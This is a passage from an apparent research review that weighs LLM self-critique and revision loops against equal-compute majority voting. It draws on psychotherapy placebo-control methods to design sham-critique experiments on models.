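Models judge their own work poorly, which helps explain this. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its answers to grade-school maths problems were right, it approved 99% of the correct ones and 84% of the wrong ones. On factual questions that required combining several documents, it approved 97% of the wrong ones. A loop that relies on such judgments will leave most mistakes uncorrected. When Reflexion received outside feedback on whether its answers were right, it beat self-consistency by a wide margin, the same pattern as in the loops that consult an answer key.

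One result favoured self-evaluation. It came from the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. Tree of Thoughts, which has a model explore partial solutions and drop the unpromising ones, easily beat voting with the same amount of computation when the model was GPT-4, though it lost with GPT-3.5. When Wang and colleagues had the method drop partial solutions at random instead, accuracy fell steeply, so the model's judgments were improving the method's accuracy. This may be because it is easier to see that three remaining numbers can't make 24 than to find a mistake in a long argument.

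Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, ran a similar comparison for programming. A model wrote a program, ran it against the tests supplied with the task, explained any failure and wrote a repair. The alternative was to write more programs and run the same tests. Self-repair benefited more from varied first drafts than from repeated repairs of the same draft. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate on a hard set of problems was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs.

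Repair worked better when the critiques were better. When a stronger model explained the failures, weaker models beat both fresh sampling and their own unaided repairs. Olausson and colleagues also had human programmers write feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with that feedback and 33.3% with its own. Each piece of feedback from either source led to 25 attempted repairs, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. GPT-4's feedback was plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, against 7 of 80 for the programmers. This is good evidence that the content of a critique can matter, even though GPT-4's own critiques helped barely more than spending the same computation on fresh samples.

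### A baseline at each method's own price

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from each set and reported no confidence intervals, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with a procedure that prices each method separately:

1. Draw 16 independent answers to every question and keep them as a pool.
2. Pick 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 answers from the pool at random, take the vote, and record the result and the number of tokens in those answers. Averaging 200 draws at each size gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
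3. Run the method under test and count every token it generates, including critiques and checks that the user would never see.
4. Read off the curve what voting scores at that cost, using a straight line between the two nearest points.
5. Compare the two on the same questions. Resampling the questions 10,000 times gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
6. Adjust for the number of methods tested. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of seven *p*-values by seven, the next by six, and so on, which makes it harder for one method to stand out by luck.

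For example, Self-Refine generated 1,374 tokens per question on grade-school maths with a 7-billion-parameter model, while one ordinary answer took about 285. Self-Refine made seven calls, but some produced little text, so it used more tokens than four ordinary answers (1,140) and fewer than six (1,710). Voting with a similar number of tokens scored 92.3%, compared with 88.7% for Self-Refine.

Mirzaei tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and four of them on the 7-billion model, using 150 grade-school and 150 competition maths problems. In 36 comparisons with voting that used the same amount of computation, no method did reliably better, ten results were reliably worse, and chance could explain the other 26. All ten losses came from three methods in which the model inspected its own output, which were Self-Refine, a version of Reflexion that always retries,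 and choosing the best of eight answers. These methods scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

| 7-billion model | One answer | Method | Voting at equal cost | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, grade-school maths | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| Forced Reflexion, grade-school maths | 88.7 | 87.3 | 92.9 | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) |
| Self-Refine, competition maths | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
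| Forced Reflexion, competition maths | 66.7 | 63.3 | 73.5 | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

Self-Refine scored exactly the same as one ordinary answer (the first column) in both 7-billion-parameter tests and in three of the four tests on smaller models. These ties suggest that the loop seldom changed the final answer, or that its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Revision therefore did little harm here, but it used several answers' worth of tokens without improving the score, while voting gained 3.6 or 6.3 points with the same number of tokens. Forced Reflexion did some harm, scoring below a single answer in both 7-billion-parameter tests.

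The count of ten is less certain than the overall pattern. Mirzaei corrected for multiple tests within each combination of model and problem set. Correcting across all 36 at once leaves two reliable losses: forced Reflexion's 10.1 points in the table, and 14.1 points when the 3-billion-parameter model chose among eight answers to competition problems. Mirzaei also thought of grouping methods by self-inspection only after seeing results. With 150 questions, the study would usually miss a difference smaller than five or six points.

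A limit of 1,024 tokens per call may also have favoured voting. The study counted answers cut off by the limit as wrong. One such answer seldom changes the result of a vote, but it makes a method that submits a single answer fail. On the 109 competition problems that every method finished with the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Choosing the best of eight scored 2.7 points higher than voting on those problems (*p* = 0.024). They were the easier problems, so this analysis isn't clearly better than the full one, but it shows that the finding of "none reliably better" depends partly on how the study treated unfinished answers.

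Counting only generated tokens favoured the loops because it left out the earlier drafts and critiques they have to reread. When Mirzaei also counted the text that the model read, the loss grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

### Judging eight answers or counting them

Comparing whole methods can't isolate the model's judgment, because the methods also produce different answers. Mirzaei therefore counted votes among the same eight answers from which the model had chosen a winner.

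| Model and test | Model chooses | Count decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, grade-school maths | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 |
| 1.5 billion, competition maths | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 |
| 3 billion, grade-school maths | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 |
| 3 billion, competition maths | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 |
| 7 billion, grade-school maths | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 |
| 7 billion, competition maths | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 |

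The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Counting also takes slightly less compute, because it doesn't need the ninth call, in which the model chooses an answer. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time, so it did little better than taking one answer at random. On competition problems, the 3-billion model did worse than a single random answer, which was right 55.7% of the time.

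The gap might close because larger models judge better, or because they disagree with the majority vote less often. Mirzaei's data suggest the second explanation. On competition problems, the smallest model overruled the majority on 55 of 150 questions, and the largest on 24. When the largest model overruled the majority and one of the two answers was right, the model's answer was the right one only a third of the time. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the majority vote. The numbers are too small to extrapolate to bigger models, but anyone with a bigger model can easily repeat the check.

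In its original form, Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. Mirzaei had therefore measured a single answer followed by a brief check. On grade-school maths, this had the best score of the seven methods relative to the computation it used, 3.9 points above voting, though the difference was not significant. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the loop stopped immediately on 77% of grade-school problems and 31% of competition problems. A psychotherapy trial can go wrong in the same way if nobody checks whether the therapists delivered the treatment. For a method that retries only under some conditions, the equivalent check is to report how often it retried.

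### Programming and stronger models

Programming suits repeated sampling because tests can pick out a correct program without a vote among the samples. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, let GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model retry problems with no feedback except that the previous attempt had failed. Within the same budget, plain retries beat Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, programming and factual questions, but the retries on factual questions relied on an answer key. On programming, the curves suggested that the more elaborate methods would overtake plain retries with a larger budget.

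Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. In one arm, the model wrote complete solutions, each independent of the others, until it had spent $2 on the problem. In another, an agent with the same $2 could run code, submit it, see the verdict and revise. In a third, three agents split the $2. Independent attempts solved the most problems for any given amount of money or number of calls.

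Dong and Shigida also worked out how much better an agent has to be to justify its price. If a method succeeds with probability *p* at cost *c*, the best method is the one with the highest −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. For example, if one attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, five attempts cost 50 cents and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An agent that costs 50 cents for one long run is worth using only if it succeeds more than 83% of the time.

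The agents lost even though they saw the verdicts on their failed programs. This is striking for methods based on feedback, but the study covers one agent framework and short, self-contained puzzles. Dong and Shigida don't extend the result to ordinary software work, where an agent must first find its way around a large codebase. The study also counted a problem as solved if the site accepted any attempt, which is realistic only where wrong submissions do little harm.

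*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* reports that Self-Refine did not reliably raise the share of correct programs on a set of programming problems and often lowered it, because the critic flagged nonexistent faults in working code and the model then introduced real ones. Using a smaller, cheaper critic raised the total cost because its feedback led to more rounds of revision. These results are consistent with the placebo-controlled experiment on code repair, in which showing the model real test failures worked no better than starting over.

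### Where revision may still win

Voting requires answers that can match. If the building manager asks for seven notices about the water supply, no two will be identical, so there will be no votes to count. Mirzaei's baseline therefore can't be used for letters, summaries or conversation, and conversation is where Self-Refine reported its largest gain. The nearest substitute is to write several notices and have a judge choose one, which brings back the problems of biased judges. Revision is also more useful in such work because it can add the missing hours to a notice and leave the rest alone, whereas changing a maths answer risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. None of the equal-compute results above shows that revision does worse than sampling in open-ended writing.

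Training can improve the judge. Mirzaei cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model trained to check answers beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters, a size at which Mirzaei's untrained model only matched it. DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses a separate model trained to check proofs. A loop that uses a trained checker is a different treatment from one that just asks a model what is wrong with its answer, so it needs to be tested separately.

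There are also theoretical reasons to expect revision to outperform independent attempts on long problems. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, treat a solution as a chain of steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰), so the model would need about 87 independent attempts on average to solve the problem. If it could always find its first mistake, keep everything before it and try that step again, it would need only about five corrections. The computation needed grows exponentially with problem length for independent attempts, but far more slowly for this kind of revision.

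Wolf and colleagues' full theoretical model requires less of the critic than this example does, since the critic must sometimes find the first mistake, but not every time. If the critic points only to errors in the second half of a 20-step solution, the chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve even after a thousand failures. Praising a bad step makes things worse, because it steers the language model back to that step. In their experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model often found the first planted error in short chains of arithmetic, but in a minority of cases it pointed to a later step. The theory also assumes that a language model never restarts from a step it has already rejected, but Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models do, and that this caused many of the models' failures.

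The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of any in these equal-cost tests. Newer comparisons of coding agents report costs, but often can't show that spending more improves results. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined the agents that offered the best accuracy for their price on seven benchmarks. In 27 of the 35 steps from one such agent to the next more expensive one, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

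Recent reasoning models also complicate the baseline, because they already criticise and revise their attempts within a single long answer. Seven independent samples from such a model therefore contain a good deal of self-critique. If a vote among them beats Self-Refine, that would be evidence against adding a separate round of critique, but it would not show how much the model gains from the critique within each answer.

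## What placebo controls can and cannot show in psychotherapy

Comparing a revision loop with a vote among several answers can show whether the loop is worth its compute, but not what the critiques contributed, because voting and revising differ in almost every respect. Isolating the effect of the critiques requires a placebo, which here would be a sham critique. Psychotherapy researchers have tried for decades to build good placebos, and their difficulties show what a sham critique would have to get right.

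### Why talking therapy has no sugar pill

*Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments* (2025) reviewed 92 trials. Every medication trial used a placebo pill, while the psychotherapy trials used 14 waiting lists, 28 usual-care groups and 20 other controls. A therapy's published benefit may therefore be measured against no treatment, while a drug's is measured against a pill and a doctor's attention.

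Therapists in a psychotherapy trial can't be blinded, because they always know which therapy they are delivering. A harder problem is that a sham therapy must offer attention and a believable rationale, which may themselves relieve distress. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) describes the psychiatrist Jerome Frank's 1961 theory that every therapy works through such factors: a working relationship, a credible rationale, a structured procedure and a healing setting.

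What counts as a placebo therefore depends on the theory. A cognitive therapist, who believes that patients recover by correcting distorted thoughts, can use sympathetic listening as the placebo. A humanistic therapist believes that empathy and acceptance cause the recovery, so for that therapist the same listening is the treatment.

### What each comparator leaves in the result

A waiting list controls only for spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean. It may also do harm, since people who expect treatment in three months may put off helping themselves, which makes the therapy look better than it is. Usual care is a tougher comparison, but it can mean anything from weekly appointments to an occasional prescription. In the depression figures given earlier, patients improved by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 in usual care. A therapy whose patients improve by 1.20 would therefore show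 a benefit of 0.83 over a waiting list and 0.56 over usual care.

The estimate falls much further when both groups receive therapy. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* (Barth et al., 2013) combined 198 studies with 15,118 patients. The seven therapies beat waiting lists with effect sizes of 0.62 to 0.92, but differed from one another by only 0.01 to 0.30.

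Comparisons with waiting lists don't always show the largest benefit from therapy. In *The efficacy of psychological interventions for anxiety in Parkinson's disease* (2026), therapies had an advantage of 0.67 over usual care or monitoring and 0.35 over waiting lists, though chance could explain the gap between the two figures. Only two trials used an active comparator. Their average advantage was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −1.75 to 2.19, which includes large effects in either direction.

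Some researchers now choose stricter controls. *Interpersonal vs. supportive group psychotherapy for depression attributed to work stress* (2025), a trial protocol, avoids usual care as a control because a difference in outcomes might reflect only how much treatment each group received. Its control group will instead receive supportive group therapy of the same frequency and duration as the treatment. By contrast, *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions in treating bulimia nervosa* (2026), a meta-analysis that also covers binge eating, relied mostly on waiting lists and found no trial that compared the therapy directly with a psychological placebo.

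Using a rival therapy as the control gives both groups attention and a rationale, but the comparison is fair only if therapists can deliver the rival therapy properly. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016), in *Biases in research*, describe a trial for adolescents with PTSD that compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy, which explores a patient's inner conflicts. The CBT therapists had five days of training from a world expert. The psychodynamic therapists had two days and were not allowed to address the trauma directly, although established psychodynamic treatments for PTSD focus on it. Checking that they followed the manual would not have exposed the problem, because the manual left out direct work on the trauma.

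### Matching the sham to the treatment

Baskin, Tierney and colleagues (2003) tested how much a placebo's design matters. They called a placebo structurally equivalent if it matched the therapy in the number and length of sessions, the format (individual or group) and the therapists' training. According to *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, they also considered whether therapists could adapt the sessions to each patient and whether patients could discuss relevant topics. Therapies beat poorly matched placebos by 0.47 and structurally equivalent ones by only 0.15.

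We cannot conclude that two thirds of the usual advantage comes from unequal hours and training, because the trials were not randomly assigned to good or bad placebos. Researchers who design a placebo carefully may also be more careful about blinding or less attached to the therapy. A well-made placebo can also include some of the treatment. If a trained therapist is free to discuss a patient's fears, some of the conversation will probably resemble the therapy under test, and the 0.15 would then understate what the techniques contribute.

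A placebo's performance may depend on who runs the trial. Leichsenring's team cites a 1983 meta-analysis of self-statement modification, a therapy that teaches people to change what they tell themselves. In trials run by its inventor, Donald Meichenbaum, the therapy did better and the placebos did considerably worse.

Recent trials try to match the control's structure to the treatment's in advance. In *Breathing control training as a treatment for functional seizures (BREATHS trial)* (2026), the control is "befriending", friendly conversation that follows a manual. The same physiotherapists deliver both arms, and the sessions have the same length and spacing. An online treatment allows closer matching because much of it is text. The control in *Randomised superiority trial evaluating an online transdiagnostic emotion regulation treatment for adolescents* (2026) has the same structure and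 number of pages as the treatment. Teenagers in the control group can reflect on school, family and friends, but they get no training in regulating their emotions.

Two arms can match on all of this and still lead participants to expect different amounts of improvement. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, Boot and colleagues (2013) argued that an active control rules out a placebo effect only if its participants expect to improve as much as the treated group does. Their main example was research on whether action video games sharpen attention, in which the control group usually played a slower game such as Tetris. People who watched short videos of the games expected the action game to help more on the kinds of test where the studies had found an advantage. This doesn't prove that expectation caused the advantage, but an active control alone could not rule it out.

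Researchers can ask participants how much they expect to improve, but it is safer to ask after explaining the treatment and before starting it. A patient who is already recovering in week three will expect to recover further, so adjusting for expectations measured then could remove some of the treatment's real effect.

Researchers can also keep the treatment constant and change only its rationale. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* describes an experiment that gave two groups of healthy volunteers the same online writing exercise. Researchers told one group that the exercise would improve their mood in the long run, and told the other only that mood affected how people did the exercise. Negative feelings fell over the long term only in the first group, so the rationale made the difference, at least in healthy people.

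A trial for panic disorder reversed the technique. One group learned to breathe in a way that raised the carbon dioxide in their breath, and the other learned to lower it. If the theory behind the usual training were right, one group should have done better, but neither did. The researchers credited the benefits to what all therapies share. But practising any deliberate change in breathing may teach patients that the sensations they fear are harmless, which would be a specific effect that the theory had misdescribed.

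### Dividing improvement into three shares

Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues (2012), in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression*, tried to estimate how much of a depressed patient's improvement comes from technique. In supportive therapy the therapist listens and encourages but teaches no method, so the researchers used it to measure the generic effect of therapy. They pooled 31 studies and estimated what percentage of the total improvement came from each source. The abstract gives the two differences involving supportive therapy, and the percentages imply the remaining figure of 0.39.

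| Source of improvement | How they measured it | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the therapy | Improvement on waiting lists and in usual care | 0.39 | 33.3% |
| Generic effect | Supportive therapy compared with those controls | 0.58 | 49.6% |
| Specific effect | Other therapies compared with supportive therapy | 0.20 | 17.1% |

The division assumes that supportive therapy contains every generic ingredient at full strength and no specific ones. If bored therapists deliver it badly, some of the generic effect will be counted as specific in the bottom row. The division also assumes that the three parts can be added together, although the 0.58 and the 0.20 come from different comparisons, partly in different trials. If waiting lists slow recovery, the first share is too small and the second too large.

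When the researchers controlled for allegiance, the advantage of the other therapies disappeared. Taken at face value, this result would reduce the specific share to zero and attribute about 40% of the improvement to events outside therapy and 60% to generic effects. That adjustment is too large if the true efficacy hypothesis is even partly right.

*Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024) updated the comparison with 48 trials and 5,075 participants. Supportive therapy again did worse than other therapies, by 0.21. But in the 14 comparisons where it was not the control, it did worse by only 0.05, with a confidence interval from 0.17 worse to 0.07 better. If untreated patients still improve by 0.39, and supportive therapy's advantage over controls is the updated 0.53, the specific share falls from about 19% to about 5%, with a range from zero to about 16% based on that interval.

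The update suggests that some researchers designed their supportive therapy to fail. *The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* similarly complains that trials often define counselling poorly when they use it as a foil for a preferred treatment. The smaller difference could have another cause, since people who favoured supportive therapy may have run the trials that took it seriously.

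In 1992 the psychologist Michael Lambert credited 40% of improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation and 15% to techniques. These figures still circulate among therapists, but Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers point out that they were impressions from the literature, not calculations. The three researchers are nearly as critical of the 2012 figures, which Cuijpers helped produce, and conclude that no existing meta-analysis can give true estimates of how much each factor contributes.

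### Taking a therapy apart

A dismantling study compares the full therapy with the same therapy minus one component. Researchers do not need to invent a sham, and therapists can deliver both treatments with conviction.

In the best-known example, Jacobson and colleagues (1996) divided 150 people with major depression among three versions of cognitive therapy. One group had only behavioural activation, which means planning and doing more rewarding or useful things. The second also learned to question negative thoughts as they arose. The third had the full therapy, which also examined the beliefs underneath those thoughts. The same four experienced cognitive therapists treated everyone. They favoured the full version, but it did no better than the others at the end of treatment or six months later.

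The result counts against the theory that patients must work on their deeper beliefs to recover. But it is weak evidence that technique is unimportant, because behavioural activation is itself a technique. The trial had only about 50 patients in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 0.56 standard deviations. A later trial suggested that behavioural activation was better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, but Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019) noted in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)* that nobody had replicated this.

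Reviews of such studies have reached slightly different conclusions. Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, pooled 27 studies and found no evidence that the components mattered. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013), in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, reviewed 66 studies and found that removing a component made no significant difference, but adding one to an existing therapy gave a small benefit of 0.14 at the end of treatment and 0.28 at follow-up. A reanalysis with different methods did not find the long-term benefit. In a third review, limited to 16 studies of depression, full treatments had an advantage of 0.21 over partial ones.

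Most of these trials were far too small. In 16 of the 22 comparisons in the depression review, researchers recruited less than a tenth of the patients they needed. Pooling helps less than usual because each study removes something different. If one component is essential and nine are useless, their average effect will look small or nonexistent.

### The dispute over equivalence

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig suggested that therapies work equally well because they share active ingredients. Researchers call the claim of equal results the "Dodo Bird Verdict", after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everybody has won the race. Its modern defenders limit it to "bona fide" therapies, meaning genuine treatments rather than sham ones designed as comparisons for a trial.

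Some strong evidence suggests that CBT works about as well as other bona fide therapies for depression. A 1998 meta-analysis found that CBT was better than other therapies, but the advantage disappeared when other researchers compared it only with bona fide therapies. In a table of meta-analyses compiled by Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, one with 41 comparisons found a difference of −0.01 between CBT and other therapies for depression, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.08.

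The same table contains results that don't fit. For PTSD, 11 comparisons favoured eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR) over CBT by 0.43. Both are bona fide therapies; in EMDR, patients recall the trauma while following a moving object with their eyes. The interval, from 0.01 to 0.86, barely excludes zero, and the individual results varied widely. For social anxiety, a separate analysis favoured CBT over psychodynamic therapy by 0.56. If the trauma therapies do differ, the 2012 test of allegiance by Munder and colleagues is weaker than it looked, because it treated them as equivalent.

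Defenders of equivalence can attribute such differences to allegiance or to a comparison therapy that was not bona fide. Sometimes they will be right, as the PTSD trial with the banned topic shows. But if reviewers decide which therapies were bona fide after seeing which ones did worse, no result could count against the claim of equivalence. Leichsenring and colleagues list both the selective exclusion of bona fide studies and the inclusion of sham ones as sources of bias.

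Critics also reply that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. For depression, a rough estimate of the smallest difference that patients would care about is 0.24 standard deviations. A trial needs 548 patients to detect a difference that small reliably, but the 46 trials in one review of CBT averaged 52. If two therapies had the same average outcome in a trial of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.54 to 0.54, so either therapy could still be better by twice the smallest difference that matters to patients.

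Pooling trials resolves much of this objection, since an interval from −0.10 to 0.08 excludes an average difference of 0.24. CBT could still differ from particular therapies, because advantages over some and disadvantages against others would cancel out in the average. Bias is also harder to remove by pooling. Only 22% of 289 depression trials in one review had a low risk of bias, and Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers warn that even meta-analyses lack the power to detect small differences when restricted to such low-bias trials.

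DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005) argue in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument* that even if the therapies work equally well, this would not show that they work in the same way, just as diet and exercise can produce the same weight loss by different means. Depression affects thoughts, habits and relationships, and improving any one of them may improve the others. Established therapies for depression seem to differ little in effectiveness on average, but how much their techniques contribute is still an open question.

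### When the subject is a model

Some of these difficulties disappear with a language model. A patient who has learned to question negative thoughts can't unlearn that skill before trying the placebo, but a model can start again from the same draft. There are also no therapists to favour one arm and no patients to drop out.

The sham can also match the real critique almost word for word. If the critique of the building manager's notice is "The notice leaves out the building and the hours", the sham might be "The recipe leaves out the oven and the minutes". The sham has the same length, tone and grammar, but it doesn't apply to the notice. No psychotherapy trial has had a placebo this close to the treatment.

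The experimenter still has to decide what belongs in the sham. The instruction "Check that you have included everything the request asked for" doesn't identify a fault in the notice, but it might well lead the model to add the missing hours. It belongs in the sham if the theory is that a critique must identify a particular fault, but it is the treatment if the theory is that any reminder to check will help. Supportive counselling in psychotherapy can likewise be either the sham or the treatment, depending on the theory being tested.

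The lesson from Boot and colleagues applies to prompt wording. A prompt that introduces the real critique as an expert's advice should introduce the sham the same way. Otherwise the model may simply be giving more weight to the text with the better introduction.

Rerunning a model also differs from recruiting more patients. A thousand runs on one question give a precise result for that question but little evidence about others. Even an experiment with 500 questions may sample only one model, whereas a trial with 500 patients samples 500 people. Another model could respond quite differently to the same critiques.

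Finally, as the experiments with filler suggest, a sham critique may help or harm. Suppose revisions score 66 after real critiques, 58 after sham critiques, and 66 when the model is told only to try again. The real critiques then added nothing to a second attempt, and the 8-point gap between real and sham critiques reflects the harm done by the sham rather than the value of the real critiques' content.

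## Sham critiques: does it matter what the critique says?

The simplest way to test whether critiques matter is to leave them out, as dismantling studies leave out one component of a therapy. AI researchers ran a few such tests early on, usually as side experiments in papers about something else. In 2026, several groups kept the feedback step but filled it with useless text, and their results varied considerably by task.

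### Early tests without a critique

In the side test by Bai and colleagues, large models revised harmful replies about as well without a critique as with one, but small models produced less harmful revisions when they had a critique. Large models may not have needed the critique because the instruction to revise already told them to remove harmful content, which they could find without help.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with summaries. They trained models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text, find a flaw in a summary and rewrite it. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, a critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the new summary mentions Minecraft. Large models improved their summaries more when they rewrote them with a critique than without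 one. Small models did not improve theirs either way.

Saunders and colleagues found the advantage over direct rewriting using critiques they had picked by rejection sampling, which means drawing several and keeping the good ones. Some of the advantage may come from the extra attempts and the selection. Their result for small models seems to contradict Bai and colleagues' result, but the tasks are very different. Noticing that advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi is harmful takes less skill than noticing what a summary has got wrong.

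Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 attempt reasoning problems repeatedly, with criticism between attempts, and found that the correctness of the criticism hardly mattered. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, attribute the apparent gains in that study to sampling and selection. Repeated attempts can raise the score even if every critique is nonsense, as with the loops that consult an answer key.

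### One draft, four critiques

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test so far on open-ended writing, where no vote or answer key can decide which version is better. The test used WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with an automatic judge. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote drafts that averaged 72.33 out of 100, then revised each one under four conditions.

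In the first condition, the prompt only asked for a better answer. In the second, the model also got the same generic critique for every draft, which mentioned correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. In the third, it got a real critique that a critic model had written for a different draft, and in the fourth, it got the critique written for the draft it was revising. The revision instructions and sampling settings were the same in all four conditions. The averages include revisions that made the draft worse.

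| Critique | Average gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic | +1.01 |
| Written for another draft | +0.55 |
| Written for this draft | +2.78 |

A second pass was worth about one point, and a critique of the right draft nearly tripled that. To express the difference as a share of the gain, subtract the gain with a sham critique from the gain with the real one, then divide by the gain with the real one:

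*content share = (real − sham) / real*

With the generic critique as the sham, the content share is (2.78 − 1.01) / 2.78, or 64%. With the shuffled critique, it is (2.78 − 0.55) / 2.78, or 80%. Both calculations use the same real critiques, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the choice of sham.

The shuffled critique gives a higher share, probably because it does some damage. Suppose the model has to revise the building manager's notice about the water supply, and the critique recommends a stronger motive for the hero's rival. A model that tries to follow this advice will make the notice worse, and a model that ignores it still has to read it. Revisions with a shuffled critique gained 0.42 points less than revisions with no critique. The 80% therefore includes credit for not misleading the model, which a developer could also achieve by leaving the critique out.

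The generic critique has the opposite weakness, because advice to be clear and relevant might do some good. Here it evidently did very little, since it came within 0.04 points of no critique. For someone deciding whether to add a critic to a revision loop, the best comparison is with no critique, which gives a share of 65%. The shuffled critique is better for testing whether the model responds to the particular faults named or just to text with the length and tone of a real critique, and the results clearly show that it responds to the faults.

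Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these four averages. In their main experiment, repeated runs on the same benchmark varied by about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 1.77-point gap between the real and generic critiques. Bias in the judge is a bigger concern. A general bias towards revised text would cancel out, because the judge scored revised text in all four arms. But critiques that ask for more detail may produce longer answers, and the judge may score those higher. Blinded human readers could check this, but the study's blinded human comparison covered models that had gone through further training, not the four kinds of revision.

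### Training the critic

The 64% applies to a critic that Kim and colleagues trained for the purpose. During training, the critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the writing model produced a revision from each critique. A judge then read the task, draft, critique and revision together. It scored whether the critique had identified a real weakness, whether the writing model had acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text had improved. Reinforcement learning made the critic more likely to write critiques that scored well.

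The researchers compared this critic with three others on the same drafts. The last column shows the result of the formula above, with the generic critique as the sham.

| Critic | Gain | Content share |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters, no special training | +1.49 | 32% |
| 8 billion, rewarded for critiques that looked good | +1.90 | 47% |
| 8 billion, rewarded when the revision was better | +2.11 | 52% |
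| 8 billion, rewarded for the whole sequence | +2.78 | 64% |

Without special training, even a critic fifteen times larger than the writer improved on a generic request by only about half a point. Self-Refine also relies on an untrained critic, so the 32% is probably more relevant to it than the 64%. Training on a judge's scores may have taught the critics which changes raise model judges' scores, which would inflate the figures in the three lower rows.

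A critique that looks better may improve the revision only slightly. On 1,000 writing tasks, Kim and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters while keeping the draft and the writer the same. The judge rated the larger critic's comments more highly every time, but the revisions improved by only 0.2 to 1.5 points out of 100. When they instead gave the same critique to a larger writer, the revisions improved by 3.1 to 5.6 points.

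A martial-arts story in which calligraphy had to shape the plot shows how this can happen. The smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the 8-billion-parameter writer largely did so. The larger critic proposed coordinated changes to the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue, but the writer made only a few isolated parts of these changes. The judge scored how well the writer followed the advice at 8.75 out of 10 for the smaller critic and 3.50 for the larger one.

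However, the comparison of writers had no sham arm. A larger model might have improved the draft just as much with a generic critique, only because it writes better. Larger writers followed the critiques more closely, by 1.0 to 1.8 points on the ten-point scale, so they probably got some benefit from the content, but the experiment can't show how much.

### Failed programs and placebo bullets

Feedback on a failed program can be factual, whereas a critique of a story is an opinion, because a computer can run the program and record which tests it failed. İşcan used such test results in the placebo-controlled experiment on code repair. The experiment covered three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 hard cases, each pairing a model with a programming problem it had failed in all eight earlier attempts.

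In every arm, the model wrote four new programs, and a case counted as solved if at least one passed both the public and hidden tests. The arms differed in what the model saw besides the problem.

| Added to the prompt | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to correct its failed solution | 23 |
| The instruction and the failed program | 8 |
| The instruction, the program and placebo bullets | 11 |
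| The instruction, the program and real test facts | 26 |
| Real test facts only | 15 |

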